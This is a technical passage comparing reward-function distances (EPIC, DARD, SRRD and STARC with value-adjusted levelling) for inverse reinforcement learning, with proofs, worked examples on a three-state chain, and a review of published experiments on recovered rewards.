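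Missing reward values are a separate problem from the one DARD addresses. A reward network returns a value for any input, so EPIC's sample formula exactly cancels shaping if that shaping applies to the network's output on every input. Values are missing when only a log of the rewards is available, or when someone decides not to trust the network outside its training data.

SRRD, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, has a canonical form with eight terms. Write $\bar R(X,Y)$ for the average reward of going from $X$ to $Y$ by a random action, where $X$ and $Y$ can each be a single state or a set of states. The canonical form is then

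$$\begin{aligned} C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') &+ \gamma \bar R(s',S_1) - \bar R(s,S_2) - \gamma \bar R(S_3,S_4)\\ &+ \gamma^2 \bar R(S_1,S_5) - \gamma \bar R(S_2,S_6)\\ &+ \gamma \bar R(S_3,S_6) - \gamma^2 \bar R(S_4,S_5). \end{aligned}$$

$S_1$ is the set of states that follow $s'$, and $S_2$ is the set of non-terminal states that follow $s$. $S_3$ contains every state from which some sampled transition starts, and $S_4$ contains the states that follow those in $S_3$. $S_5$ contains the states that follow those in $S_1$, and $S_6$ contains the states that follow those in $S_2$. The next table traces the shaping through the terms.

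| Term | Shaping it removes | Shaping it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma \bar R(s',S_1)$ | $\gamma\Phi(s')$ | $\gamma^2\Phi(S_1)$ |
| $-\bar R(s,S_2)$ | $-\Phi(s)$ | $-\gamma\Phi(S_2)$ |
| $-\gamma \bar R(S_3,S_4)$ | none | $\gamma\Phi(S_3)-\gamma^2\Phi(S_4)$ |
| $\gamma^2 \bar R(S_1,S_5)$ | $\gamma^2\Phi(S_1)$ | $\gamma^3\Phi(S_5)$ |
| $-\gamma \bar R(S_2,S_6)$ | $-\gamma\Phi(S_2)$ | $-\gamma^2\Phi(S_6)$ |
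| $\gamma \bar R(S_3,S_6)$ | $\gamma\Phi(S_3)$ and $-\gamma^2\Phi(S_6)$ | none |
| $-\gamma^2 \bar R(S_4,S_5)$ | $-\gamma^2\Phi(S_4)$ and $\gamma^3\Phi(S_5)$ | none |

The terms in the first two rows work as in DARD, with separate sets of successors for $s$ and $s'$. The third term averages over the whole sample, as in EPIC. Nyanhongo and colleagues include it because DARD covers only the neighbourhood of one transition. These three terms leave four potentials, which the remaining four terms remove.

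The choice of $S_5$ and $S_6$ also determines which rewards the formula needs. In the first five rows, the states in the second set follow those in the first, so the sample is likely to contain those transitions. The last two rows combine sets that need not be connected, but the sample will still contain some of the transitions between them, because $S_2$ is part of $S_3$ and $S_1$ is part of $S_4$, and the sample contains moves from $S_2$ to $S_6$ and from $S_1$ to $S_5$. Shaping cancels exactly if every reward the formula needs is available. If the sample contains every transition between its states under every action, EPIC, DARD and SRRD all have the same canonical form.

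### The error bounds for missing transitions

Nyanhongo and colleagues compare the three methods by a relative shaping error. This is the shaping that remains after canonicalisation, not counting any part that is constant across transitions, divided by an upper limit on the size of the unshaped canonical reward. Let $M$ be the largest absolute potential and $Z$ the largest absolute unshaped reward. They prove these bounds:

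| Method | Largest leftover shaping | Limit on the canonical reward | Bound on the relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRRD | $2M$ | $6Z$ | $M/3Z$ |
| DARD | $2M$ | $3Z$ | $2M/3Z$ |
| EPIC | $2M$ | $2Z$ | $M/Z$ |

The theorem assumes that the two rewards differ only by shaping, that both samples contain the same transitions, and that almost no transitions are missing where the second state follows from the first. The missing transitions are then all in the terms that pair unconnected states, and in the worst case those terms drop out.

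The leftover shaping has the same limit in all three rows, so the order of the bounds depends only on the third column, which counts the terms still in the formula, each of size at most $Z$. By this measure, a method improves by having more terms, even if they don't remove any shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is conservative and may not predict how the methods rank in practice.

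The proof contains a better argument for SRRD. The common limit of $2M$ appears only when the discount factor is rounded up to 1. Before that step, the worst-case leftovers are at most $(1+\gamma)M$ for EPIC, $\gamma(1+\gamma)M$ for DARD and $\gamma^2(1+\gamma)M$ for SRRD. With $\gamma=0.5$, these limits are $1.5M$, $0.75M$ and $0.375M$, which gives SRRD a real advantage. With $\gamma=0.99$, they are $1.99M$, $1.97M$ and $1.95M$, which are practically the same. But EPIC's leftover consists of the potentials of two individual states, so in its worst case all the original shaping remains. The leftovers of DARD and SRRD are averages over several states, and these averages probably vary less from one transition to another.

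### Testing SRRD on small samples

The experiments on sparse samples used a 20 × 20 gridworld and a 20 × 20 version of Bouncing Balls. For each trial, Nyanhongo and colleagues generated a reward and a shaped version of it, with shaping between one and five times as large as the reward. They sampled transitions separately for each reward by following a random policy, so the two samples could differ, and computed the distance over the transitions that appeared in both. The correct distance was always 0. They averaged each comparison over 200 trials and varied the number of rollouts from 1 to 2,000.

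In the first condition, the agent had a 10% chance of jumping to a random state at each step, so more rollouts meant better coverage. All three methods improved as coverage grew, and SRRD approached zero soonest. DARD was generally second and EPIC third, and all three generally did better than a Pearson distance on the raw rewards.

The second condition allowed moves only between adjacent states. In the gridworld, this leaves at most 1,600 of 640,000 conceivable transitions, or 0.25%, and further rollouts can't add to them. Here EPIC did hardly better than the raw Pearson distance, while SRRD clearly outperformed the other methods. This result is the more relevant one because most physical environments have similar constraints.

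Both conditions test only whether a method assigns a small distance to equivalent rewards. A method that assigned a small distance to every pair would pass, so the results don't establish that SRRD can detect a real difference in a sparse sample. A separate experiment, which classifies agents by their recovered rewards, does require a method to detect such differences. SRRD also needs more computation than EPIC. With $N_V$ transitions to compare and $N_M$ samples for the averages, the computation for SRRD and DARD grows as $N_VN_M^2$, while EPIC's grows as the larger of $N_VN_M$ and $N_M^2$.

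### A rule for coverage, and a check

The coverage distribution should include every transition that a policy optimised for either reward could plausibly make, and exclude those that are impossible in every environment where someone might use the reward. Demonstrations alone cover too few of these transitions. A reasonable default is to mix expert and random behaviour within the same episode, as in PointMaze, so that the agent gets past obstacles and then strays from the expert's path. If the reward is sparse, the sample also needs enough transitions with nonzero reward. In small random samples from Bouncing Balls, every reward was often zero, which leaves the correlation undefined.

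The choice of canonicalisation method depends on which transitions have reliable reward values. EPIC suits rewards that are reliable for any pair of states, or comparisons that must still hold if the dynamics change. DARD is better for learned rewards in a stable environment, provided that a good transition model is available and neighbouring transitions have clearly different rewards. SRRD suits rewards known only on a sparse sample of transitions.

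Recomputing all the distances under a second coverage distribution is a way to check whether the ranking of the rewards holds. The distances themselves will usually change, which is not a problem. If the ranking changes, it depends on the coverage, and the next step is to find the transitions responsible and decide whether they matter.

The second distribution has to reach states that the first one misses. In PointMaze, Mirage ranks best of the five rewards under six of the seven distributions, and only the mixture shows that it is flawed. Checking both random and expert rollouts would have put Mirage first both times. Starting episodes from many states helps, and so does adding rollouts from policies trained on the recovered rewards, if they exist. AIRL produces such a policy as a by-product, but in the maze that policy behaved well even though new policies trained on its reward did not,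 so its rollouts can miss the regions where the reward is worst. If a reward can be queried anywhere, it also helps to search for the states with the highest canonical reward and include them in the sample, since an agent that optimises the reward will probably try to reach them.

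## Choosing between one fixed environment and all environments: STARC

AIRL's reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ and the state-only maximum entropy reward rank all policies in the chain in the same order, yet their EPIC distance is 0.257. Someone who will only use these rewards in the chain needs a distance that is zero for this pair. Skalse and colleagues propose STARC, a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment.

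### The recipe

A STARC distance takes the dynamics $\tau$ and the discount factor as fixed. It has three steps.

1. Replace each reward $R$ with a canonical version $c(R)$. The function $c$ must be linear and may change $R$ only by potential shaping and next-state redistribution. Two rewards must get the same canonical version exactly when they differ only in those two ways.
2. Divide $c(R)$ by its size under some norm, which removes the scale. If $c(R)$ is zero, leave it as it is.
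3. Measure the distance between the two results, using a norm or any metric that stays within constant factors of one.

EPIC follows the same plan, but its first step removes only shaping. DARD's first step also targets only shaping, and Skalse and colleagues have doubts about its method. DARD's canonical reward is not always a shaped version of the original, because its last term depends jointly on $s$ and $s'$. Applying the transformation twice can give a different result from applying it once, and it is unclear whether the transformed reward ranks policies in the same order as the original.

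*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a STARC distance that runs from 0, for rewards that order policies the same way, to 1, for rewards that order them the opposite way. With Euclidean norms in steps 2 and 3, halving the result gives this scale. Unrelated rewards should then be at 0.707, as they are under EPIC, because two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are $\sqrt2$ apart, although the paper puts them at about 0.5. The STARC distances for the chain below use this Euclidean scale. They are also defined for the zero reward, which is 0.5 away from any reward that prefers some policies to others. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses STARC distances to study how far a wrong model of the demonstrator can distort the inferred reward.

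### Value-adjusted levelling

The most practical canonicalisation that Skalse and colleagues offer is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. Choose any policy $\pi$, keep it fixed, and compute its value function $V^\pi$ under the reward $R$. Then

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

This is the advantage of action $a$, the expected return from taking $a$ once and then following $\pi$, minus the expected return from following $\pi$ from the start.

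Shaping cancels because adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward lowers $V^\pi(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$ in every state. The two value terms then contribute $\Phi(s)-\gamma\Phi(S')$, which is the shaping with its sign reversed. The formula also averages the reward over next states, so its result doesn't depend on $s'$. Redistribution disappears because it never changes that average.

In the chain, let $\pi$ choose left and right with equal probability, and write $r(s)$ for the average reward of the two actions in state $s$. The values satisfy

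$$V(1) = r(1)+\tfrac14\big(V(1)+V(2)\big),\quad V(2)=r(2)+\tfrac14\big(V(1)+V(3)\big),\quad V(3)=r(3)+\tfrac14\big(V(2)+V(3)\big).$$

The solution is (−1.821, 0.083, 2.574) for the maximum entropy reward and (−1.821, −2.114, −1.821) for $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The canonical reward for going right from state 2 is therefore $-0.105-0.083+\tfrac12(2.574)=1.099$ for the maximum entropy reward and $-0.105+2.114-\tfrac12(1.821)=1.099$ for AIRL's. The canonical rewards for the other moves are also equal.

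| Move | Max entropy, state-only | AIRL, $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ | Canonical version of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left | −1.39 | −1.39 | −0.48 |
| 1, right | −1.39 | −0.29 | 0.48 |
| 2, left | −0.11 | −2.30 | −1.10 |
| 2, right | −0.11 | −0.11 | 1.10 |
| 3, left | 1.91 | −1.39 | −0.62 |
| 3, right | 1.91 | −0.29 | 0.62 |

A reward for the chain has 18 entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state, but canonicalisation leaves only three independent numbers. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, it leaves $n(k-1)$. A maximum entropy demonstrator's policy also has $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. The counts match because such a policy determines the reward up to shaping, redistribution and (if we don't know how noisy the demonstrator is) scale, which are the three things that STARC ignores. If two algorithms reproduce the same maximum entropy policy exactly, the STARC distance between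 their rewards is zero, whatever rule each used to choose among the rewards that fit. A positive distance must then come from an imperfect fit or from a different model of the demonstrator.

Skalse and colleagues remark that $V^\pi$ could be computed in a different environment where that is easier, but their proof covers only shaping. If one reward gives 10 for a jump that is impossible in the chain, $V^\pi$ changes in any environment where $\pi$ can make the jump, and the redistribution no longer cancels. It is safer to compute $V^\pi$ in the environment where the comparison has to hold.

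Another option is to use the smallest reward, by some norm, among the rewards that differ from $R$ only by shaping and redistribution. There is exactly one such reward for any weighted Euclidean norm. This choice gives tighter regret bounds than VAL, but Skalse and colleagues found that it took too much computation to use in their experiments.

### Soundness and completeness

EPIC's regret bound concerns the return an agent loses, measured against the size of the reward. Skalse and colleagues measure the loss against the range of returns that the environment makes possible. Write $G_1$ and $G_2$ for expected return under $R_1$ and $R_2$. A distance $d$ is sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, for all rewards and all policies with $G_2(\pi_2)\ge G_2(\pi_1)$,

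$$G_1(\pi_1)-G_1(\pi_2)\;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi G_1(\pi)-\min_\pi G_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

The left-hand side is the return under $R_1$ lost when an agent switches from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ because $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high. Neither policy has to be optimal, so the bound also covers an optimiser that stops early.

Completeness is the corresponding lower bound. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant $L$ such that, for any two rewards, some such switch loses at least $L\,(\max_\pi G_1(\pi)-\min_\pi G_1(\pi))\,d(R_1,R_2)$. A complete distance must also be zero between two rewards if all policies have the same return under each of them. A small value of a sound distance guarantees low regret, and completeness adds the converse, that low regret guarantees a small value. Every STARC distance has both properties when there are finitely many states and actions.

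The rewards (0, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1) show why the definition covers policies that aren't optimal. Any policy that is optimal under one reward is also optimal under the other. But consider two worse policies that start in state 1. The first goes right with probability 2/7 at each step in state 1 and always goes right in the other states. The second moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 forever. Both return −4/3 under (−1, 0, 1), so switching from the first to the second loses nothing under that reward. Under (0, 0, 1), the switch reduces the return from 2/9 to 0. Returns under (0, 0, 1) range from 0 to 1/2, so the loss is 4/9 of the range. No switch that keeps the return under (−1, 0, 1) from falling loses more. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 0.166.

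The proof of soundness follows the proof of EPIC's bound until the last step, which multiplies the regret by the size of the canonical reward. STARC has an advantage at this step because it canonicalises rewards under known dynamics, so a reward that gives every policy the same return becomes zero. The size of the canonical reward is then at most a constant times the range of returns.

The completeness proof is geometric. It represents each policy as a vector of how often the policy makes each transition, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected return is the dot product of this vector with the reward, so a reward is a linear function on the set of all such vectors. This set is a polytope that contains a small ball extending in every direction that affects returns. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ point in different directions, there are two policies on opposite sides of the ball that are equally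 good under $R_2$ but whose returns under $R_1$ differ by an amount that grows with the angle between the rewards.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two sound and complete distances differ by at most constant factors, and conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC. That conclusion is probably too strong in practice, because the constants depend on the environment and can be large, and two distances that agree up to constant factors can still rank the same rewards differently.

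### Why EPIC is not sound

EPIC's canonical form leaves next-state redistribution in the reward, and a large enough redistribution term can hide everything else. In the deterministic chain, let $N$ be a reward that gives 1 for the impossible jump from state 1 to state 3 and 0 for every other transition. No policy can collect it, so it has no effect on behaviour. Let $R_1$ be a reward that gives 1 for entering state 3. For any positive $\epsilon$, an agent with reward $N+\epsilon R_1$ goes to state 3 and stays there, while an agent with reward $N-\epsilon R_1$ avoids it, so each agent's policy is the worst possible one under the other's reward.

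| $\epsilon$ | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.160 | 0.555 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.062 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0016 | 0.0062 | 1 |

In the EPIC column, all 18 combinations of state, action and next state have equal weight. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, both canonical rewards approach the canonical version of $N$, so their correlation approaches 1. Restricting the coverage to the six possible moves only raises the distance from 0.016 to 0.029 at $\epsilon=0.01$, because the jump still enters the averages that canonicalisation uses. DARD, here computed over the six possible moves, has the same problem because its last term can pair state 1 with state 3. Skalse and colleagues leave open whether DARD has a regret bound, but this pair of rewards shows that it cannot have the kind that soundness requires. STARC averages the reward over next states that can occur, which removes $N$ and leaves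 $\epsilon R_1$ and $-\epsilon R_1$.

Skalse and colleagues prove a more general theorem. It covers any distance that canonicalises linearly, removes only potential shaping, and then normalises as EPIC does. For any such distance, whatever its norms and whatever the environment, there are pairs of rewards with opposed optimal policies whose distance is arbitrarily close to zero. The proof uses the same construction, with a pure redistribution term much larger than two opposite rewards.

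This is consistent with the regret bound that Gleave and colleagues proved for EPIC. Their bound is proportional to the size of the reward, while this result measures regret against the most the agent could earn. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that starts in state 1 can earn at most 0.01 under $N+\epsilon R_1$. If it optimises the other reward, it earns 0, so its regret is 0.01. EPIC's bound for this pair is about 3.1 because $N$ makes the reward large. The bound therefore holds, and regret goes to zero along with the distance as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, but the agent still loses everything it could have earned.

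Skalse and colleagues argue that loss should be measured relative to what is achievable, since absolute loss depends on an arbitrary scale. This is hard to dispute for a fixed environment, but EPIC's small distance makes more sense if the dynamics might change. If the jump from state 1 to state 3 became possible, both rewards would assign it about a hundred times the value that $\epsilon R_1$ assigns to entering state 3, and both agents would try to make the jump as often as they could. The construction is also less artificial than it looks, because two learned rewards could share large errors on impossible transitions, which would make them look more alike than they are.

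EPIC isn't complete either, even if we consider every environment at once. Suppose one reward is 1 when going right from state 2 leads to state 3, 0.1 when it leads to state 1, and 0 otherwise. Another reward swaps the 1 and the 0.1. Under any dynamics, both rewards can only favour going right from state 2, so they rank all policies in the same order. Yet with equal weight on all 18 combinations, their EPIC distance is 0.72, about the same as for unrelated rewards. A large EPIC distance therefore doesn't prove that there is an environment where two rewards would lead to different behaviour.

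### The same two rewards after a change of controls

AIRL's reward and the state-only maximum entropy reward explain the demonstrations in the chain equally well, but they lead to opposite behaviour once someone swaps the controls. The agent with AIRL's reward keeps pressing "right" and ends up in state 1, while the agent with the maximum entropy reward still goes to state 3. Under the maximum entropy reward, always pressing "right" is now the worst possible policy.

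| Distance between the two rewards | Original controls | Swapped controls |
|---|---|---|
| STARC, with VAL | 0 | 0.997 |
| DARD | 0.016 | 0.994 |
| EPIC, over the six possible moves | 0.257 | 0.959 |
| EPIC, over all 18 combinations | 0.702 | 0.702 |

STARC gives 0 for the original chain because the two rewards rank all policies the same way there. DARD gives a distance close to 0, but not exactly 0, because its last term still includes rewards for combinations that cannot occur. DARD is therefore not complete, which Skalse and colleagues also prove with their own example. The figures assume that DARD draws the actions for $S'$, for $S''$ and for the reward between them separately. If the same draw is used for the action that leads to $S'$ and for that reward, the distance in the original chain is 0.073.

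The two EPIC rows show how much the environment can affect the distance through the coverage distribution. EPIC's canonical form doesn't use the dynamics, but a sample of possible moves reflects them. In the original chain, pressing "right" and arriving somewhere better go together on every sampled move, so the two rewards look fairly similar, with a distance of 0.257. When every combination of state, action and next state is equally likely, that link disappears. One reward is for pressing a button and the other is for being in a place, so their correlation is only 0.014 and the distance rises to 0.702. The larger distance is a better guide for someone who knows nothing about the environment where the rewards will be used.

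STARC and DARD can detect the effect of the new controls only if we compute them with the new dynamics. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* states that DARD assumes the dynamics will stay similar during deployment. Skalse and colleagues don't consider the dependence on $\tau$ a meaningful limitation, because anyone who wants to evaluate a reward in another environment can use that environment's dynamics. This works if the other environment is available. For example, a robot designer who can simulate several levels of friction could compute the distance at each level and report the largest. If nobody knows how the dynamics will change, the designer can't simulate the new environment, and a distance of 0 in the original chain doesn't show that the rewards will agree there.

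### How closely each distance tracks regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of comparing rewards on small random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and $\gamma=0.95$. They generated 192 environments and 16 pairs of random rewards in each. Two independent random rewards are almost always unrelated, so they moved from one reward of each pair towards the other in 16 steps, which gave 49,152 comparisons. For each comparison, they optimised a policy for each reward, measured its regret under the other reward as a share of the range of returns, and averaged the two regrets.

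The table gives the correlation between distance and regret. The middle column uses Euclidean norms for both normalisation and distance, as EPIC and DARD do. The last column gives the best result over all the norms tested.

| Canonicalisation | Euclidean norms | Best norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 |
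| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 |

VAL is clearly ahead with Euclidean norms, but its lead over DARD falls from 0.074 to 0.012 when each method uses its best norms. The version of VAL that removes only shaping then does slightly better than the full one. That result uses an ordinary norm in the normalisation step and, in the distance step, a norm that weights each transition by its probability under the dynamics. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this weighting may have much the same effect as removing redistribution, because it gives impossible transitions no weight and unlikely ones little.

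VAL is much less sensitive to a bad choice of norm. Its correlation with regret never falls below 0.707 as long as the rewards are normalised, while EPIC's canonical form drops to 0.052 with one combination of norms and the shaping-only version of VAL drops below zero with several. VAL did better than EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations. But VAL's correlation still ranges from 0.707 to 0.873, so the theoretical equivalence of all STARC distances guarantees little in practice. Using the $L_1$ norm (the sum of absolute values) for both steps gave 0.873, so it is a better default than the Euclidean norm.

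These environments favour STARC in one respect, because their rewards contained a lot of redistribution for it to remove. Every combination of state, action and next state had an independent random reward, and moves had random outcomes. A learned reward that hardly depends on the next state would contain much less redistribution. The test also computed regret only from optimal policies, whereas soundness and completeness concern all pairs of policies.

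A second experiment used Reacher, a simulated robot arm, where the states are continuous and the theorems don't apply. Skalse and colleagues used a neural network to approximate $V^\pi$ for a random policy, and compared several rewards with the true one. They didn't halve the distances, so the maximum distance was 2.

| Reward | Estimated distance from the true reward |
|---|---|
| True reward plus random shaping | 0.90 |
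| Second, less important target added | 1.26 |
| Random | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the correct distances in the first and last rows are 0 and 2. Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflated values to noise, which always adds to a sum of absolute differences. Imperfect value estimates probably contribute too. VAL removes shaping only if the estimates of $V^\pi$ for the two rewards differ by exactly $\Phi$, and two separately trained networks won't achieve this. EPIC's sample formula doesn't have this problem, because if both rewards use the same batch, shaping cancels exactly. When estimating STARC this way, it helps to also measure the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself, and to treat distances of about that size as zero.

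The appendix describes another test reward, which equals the true reward on possible transitions and is random on impossible ones. STARC should treat this reward as identical to the true one, but the results table omits it.

### The cost of policy evaluation

Nyanhongo and colleagues object to using value functions. The main reason for comparing rewards directly is to avoid the computation needed to learn policies, but policy evaluation is itself iterative and can take a comparable amount of computation to value iteration, a standard method for finding optimal policies. They find this "somewhat contradictory" and restrict their own work to distances that need only samples. They also describe VAL's correlation with regret as only marginally tighter than EPIC's and DARD's, which is fair for the best norms but less so for Euclidean ones.

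The objection is strongest in large environments, where each reward needs its own value network. Even there, evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding a good one, because the agent doesn't have to explore or improve. We can also reuse the same rollouts for every reward, since changing the reward doesn't change what a fixed policy does. If we estimate $V^\pi$ by averaging returns over these shared rollouts instead of training networks, shaping cancels along each rollout except for a final term that shrinks as the rollout gets longer. This removes one source of error in the Reacher results, but it requires many rollouts from each state. In an environment with a few thousand states, VAL requires solving one set of linear equations per reward, so computation time is not a good reason to avoid it.

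### Which distance to use

The choice depends mainly on what we know about the dynamics under which the rewards will be used.

| Dynamics | Distance | Limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Known, or open to sampling, and fixed | STARC with VAL, preferably with $L_1$ norms | Needs policy evaluation for each reward; estimates can be far too large in continuous environments |
| Fixed, but policy evaluation is too expensive | DARD | Needs a transition model; has no regret guarantee |
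| Unknown, with rewards that are reliable on any transition | EPIC over all combinations | Can be large for equivalent rewards and small for opposed ones |
| Unknown, with rewards known only on a log of transitions | SRRD | Leaves some shaping in place when the log lacks transitions that the formula needs |
| Due to change in a known way | STARC under the new dynamics, or the largest value over several candidates | Covers only the candidates tested |
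| Due to change in an unknown way | EPIC over all combinations | Unreliable for learned rewards on transitions unlike their training data |

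## What published comparisons of recovered rewards found

Published studies have measured how far recovered rewards are from a known true reward, and how well rewards can be used to identify the agents whose behaviour they explain. None of the studies covered here compares maximum margin, maximum entropy, adversarial and Bayesian rewards on identical demonstrations, or reports the distance between two rewards that different algorithms recovered from the same data, so we have to draw inferences from less direct comparisons.

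### More demonstrations, smaller distances

Sanghvi and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. They tested maximum causal entropy against the two faster estimators from economics, the conditional choice probability method (CCP) and nested pseudo-likelihood (NPL). In each environment, all three methods learned from the same expert, used the same features and followed the same rule of stopping when the gradient became small enough. Sanghvi and colleagues don't say whether each method received the same trajectories or only the same number of them.

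| Environment | Form of the reward | Expert | Trajectories | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacleworld | Linear in three features: path, obstacle, goal | Entropy-seeking | 1 to 50 | 3 |
| MountainCar | A separate value for each of 10,000 states | Entropy-seeking | 100 to 1,000 | 3 |
| Objectworld | Neural network on distances to coloured objects | Optimal, with 30% random noise | 1 to 200 | 5 |

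They scored each result in four ways. They measured the recovered reward's EPIC distance from the true reward and its expected value difference, which is regret under the true reward. The algorithm also outputs a noisy policy, and they measured how much true return that policy loses and how unlikely it makes the expert's path.

In Obstacleworld, maximum causal entropy did well on every measure with only a few trajectories. CCP and NPL had large EPIC distances at first but caught up as the number of trajectories grew. The difference is due to the three features. An expert that walks around one obstacle provides evidence about every obstacle on the map, and maximum causal entropy uses only the demonstrations' feature totals. CCP and NPL also need an estimate of what the expert does in each state, and a few trajectories leave most states unvisited.

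Whether NPL recovers the reward also depends on where data are missing. In a further test, Sanghvi and colleagues withheld the estimates of the expert's policy from part of the Obstacleworld grid. NPL still recovered the reward when the gap was a diagonal corridor, because the estimates on either side lead an agent back towards the goal, but it failed when the gap was the whole area below the corridor. Maximum causal entropy did well in both cases.

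No method had this advantage in MountainCar, a task in which a car has to get up a hill. The reward had a separate value for each state, so evidence about one state gave no direct information about another. All three methods did poorly at first and reached similar scores on every measure at about 400 trajectories. The experimenters also had to estimate the dynamics from expert trajectories, which may have contributed to the early errors. In Objectworld, the methods again did poorly at first and improved together, with one exception in the EPIC distances.

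The paper plots its EPIC distances without printing the values, and it doesn't name the coverage distribution. So we can see whether the distances rise or fall, but we can't compare their size with distances from other studies.

The agreement in the first two environments is roughly what the theory predicts. The expert there behaves exactly as all three methods assume, and the features can express the true reward, so the only obstacle is a shortage of data. The Objectworld expert violates the assumption because it makes random mistakes at the same rate whether the stakes are high or low. More data doesn't remove the error this causes in the recovered reward. Suppose an agent in the three-state chain has the true reward (0, 0, 1) and acts at random 30% of the time, so it goes right with probability 0.85 in every state. If we observe each state equally often, the state-only maximum entropy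 reward that makes these choices most likely is about (−1.50, −0.08, 2.24). Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this reward gives state 2 a value of 0.38 instead of 0. With equal weight on the three states, its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.19.

When data are plentiful, the practical difference between the methods is speed. In MountainCar, training took 4,196 seconds with maximum causal entropy, 589 with NPL and 194 with CCP. On a 64 × 64 Objectworld grid, it took 10,699, 341 and 104 seconds respectively.

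### When the distance and the policy disagree

The exception in Objectworld occurred on a 32 × 32 grid with four colours. The CCP reward was much closer to the true reward by EPIC distance than the other two were, but all three methods had similar expected value differences. Sanghvi and colleagues consider this a limitation of EPIC. They argue that because EPIC compares rewards without computing a policy, it can separate rewards that lead to similar optimal policies but aren't equivalent by its definition.

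That is right for Objectworld itself. The same thing happens in the chain, where if the true reward is (0, 0, 1), neither (0, 0.1, 1) nor (0, 0.9, 1) causes any regret, but their EPIC distances from the truth are 0.05 and 0.46. The larger distance is not an error, because the two rewards can lead to opposite choices elsewhere, for example between state 2 and a gamble on state 3.

The CCP reward may therefore have been better in a way that could not be seen on the original grid. Rearranging the coloured objects and training new policies on each recovered reward would test this, but Sanghvi and colleagues report no such test. A STARC distance might not have removed the disagreement either, because it also responds to how a reward ranks bad policies, while the expected value difference depends only on the best policy.

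Gleave and colleagues ran a transfer test in PointMaze. They trained new policies on each learned reward in the original maze, then in a second version with the wall moved, where a policy from the first maze runs into the wall. The table gives each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under random rollouts, the correlation implied by that distance, and the policies' average returns under the true reward.

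| Reward | Distance | Correlation | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.997 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.991 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.35 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | −0.20 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The two rewards with a small distance produced good policies in both mazes, while the two AIRL rewards failed in both. Gleave and colleagues also measured the distance during reward training and found that it closely followed the regret of policies trained on the unfinished rewards. The AIRL rewards improved more slowly and less steadily than the other two.

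The distances are less informative about small differences. The regression reward is closer to the true reward than the preference reward is, but the preference reward produced better policies when the wall was moved. Those policies also had higher returns than policies trained on the true reward, with non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The preference reward was presumably easier to optimise in that maze. A distance between rewards isn't meant to measure ease of optimisation, since potential shaping can make a reward much easier to learn from without changing the distance.

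AIRL's policies did well in the original maze, and Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that the final rewards are reasonable on the transitions these policies make. The rewards' distances under expert rollouts don't fit this explanation very well. AIRL's policies do about as well as the expert, so they should make similar transitions. But on the expert's transitions, the state-only reward is at a distance of 0.520 from the true reward and the state-action reward is at 0.930, which implies that the state-action reward has a correlation of −0.73 with the true reward.

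There are at least three possible reasons. The policy learned from a reward that changed throughout training, and the final reward is only the last version. EPIC also evaluates the learned reward on transitions that never occurred, where a network's output may be arbitrary. And the state-action form of AIRL ideally converges to $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which EPIC doesn't treat as equivalent to a state-only reward even when both rank all policies the same way. The third reason can't be the full explanation, because a policy trained from scratch on an accurate $\log\pi$ should have succeeded in the original maze.

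These results don't show that AIRL would do worse than the other methods on equal data. AIRL received 100,000 time steps of expert demonstrations, while regression trained on 10 million time steps labelled with the true reward, and the preference method trained on 5 million with comparisons derived from that reward. The experimenters tuned the settings of those two methods and mostly used default settings for AIRL, but they also ran AIRL five times and kept the run with the highest true return, which favours AIRL. They say they aimed to evaluate distances rather than algorithms.

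### Two wrong rewards need not be alike

Neither study measured the distance between the recovered rewards, but their distances from the true reward limit what it could be. The EPIC distance between two rewards at an angle $\theta$ is $\sin(\theta/2)$, so the state-only AIRL reward is about 70° from the true reward and the state-action one about 102°. The angle between these two recovered rewards is therefore between 32° and 172°, which means their EPIC distance could be anywhere from 0.28 (moderately similar) to 0.997 (almost exact opposites).

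For the regression and preference rewards, the same calculation gives a distance between 0.03 and 0.10. Two rewards that are both close to the truth must be close to each other, but if both are far from it, we know hardly anything about how they compare. Two algorithms with the same score against a benchmark may therefore have made quite different mistakes, so a table of distances from the truth can't replace a table of distances between every pair.

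### Identifying agents from recovered rewards

Nyanhongo and colleagues computed distances between recovered rewards to test whether a reward reveals which agent produced the behaviour it was recovered from. For each of several agents, they collected many sets of trajectories and recovered one reward from each set. They used 70% of the rewards, labelled by agent, as a training set. A nearest-neighbour classifier then assigned each remaining reward to the most common agent among the training rewards closest to it. If a distance works well, rewards from the same agent should be close together.

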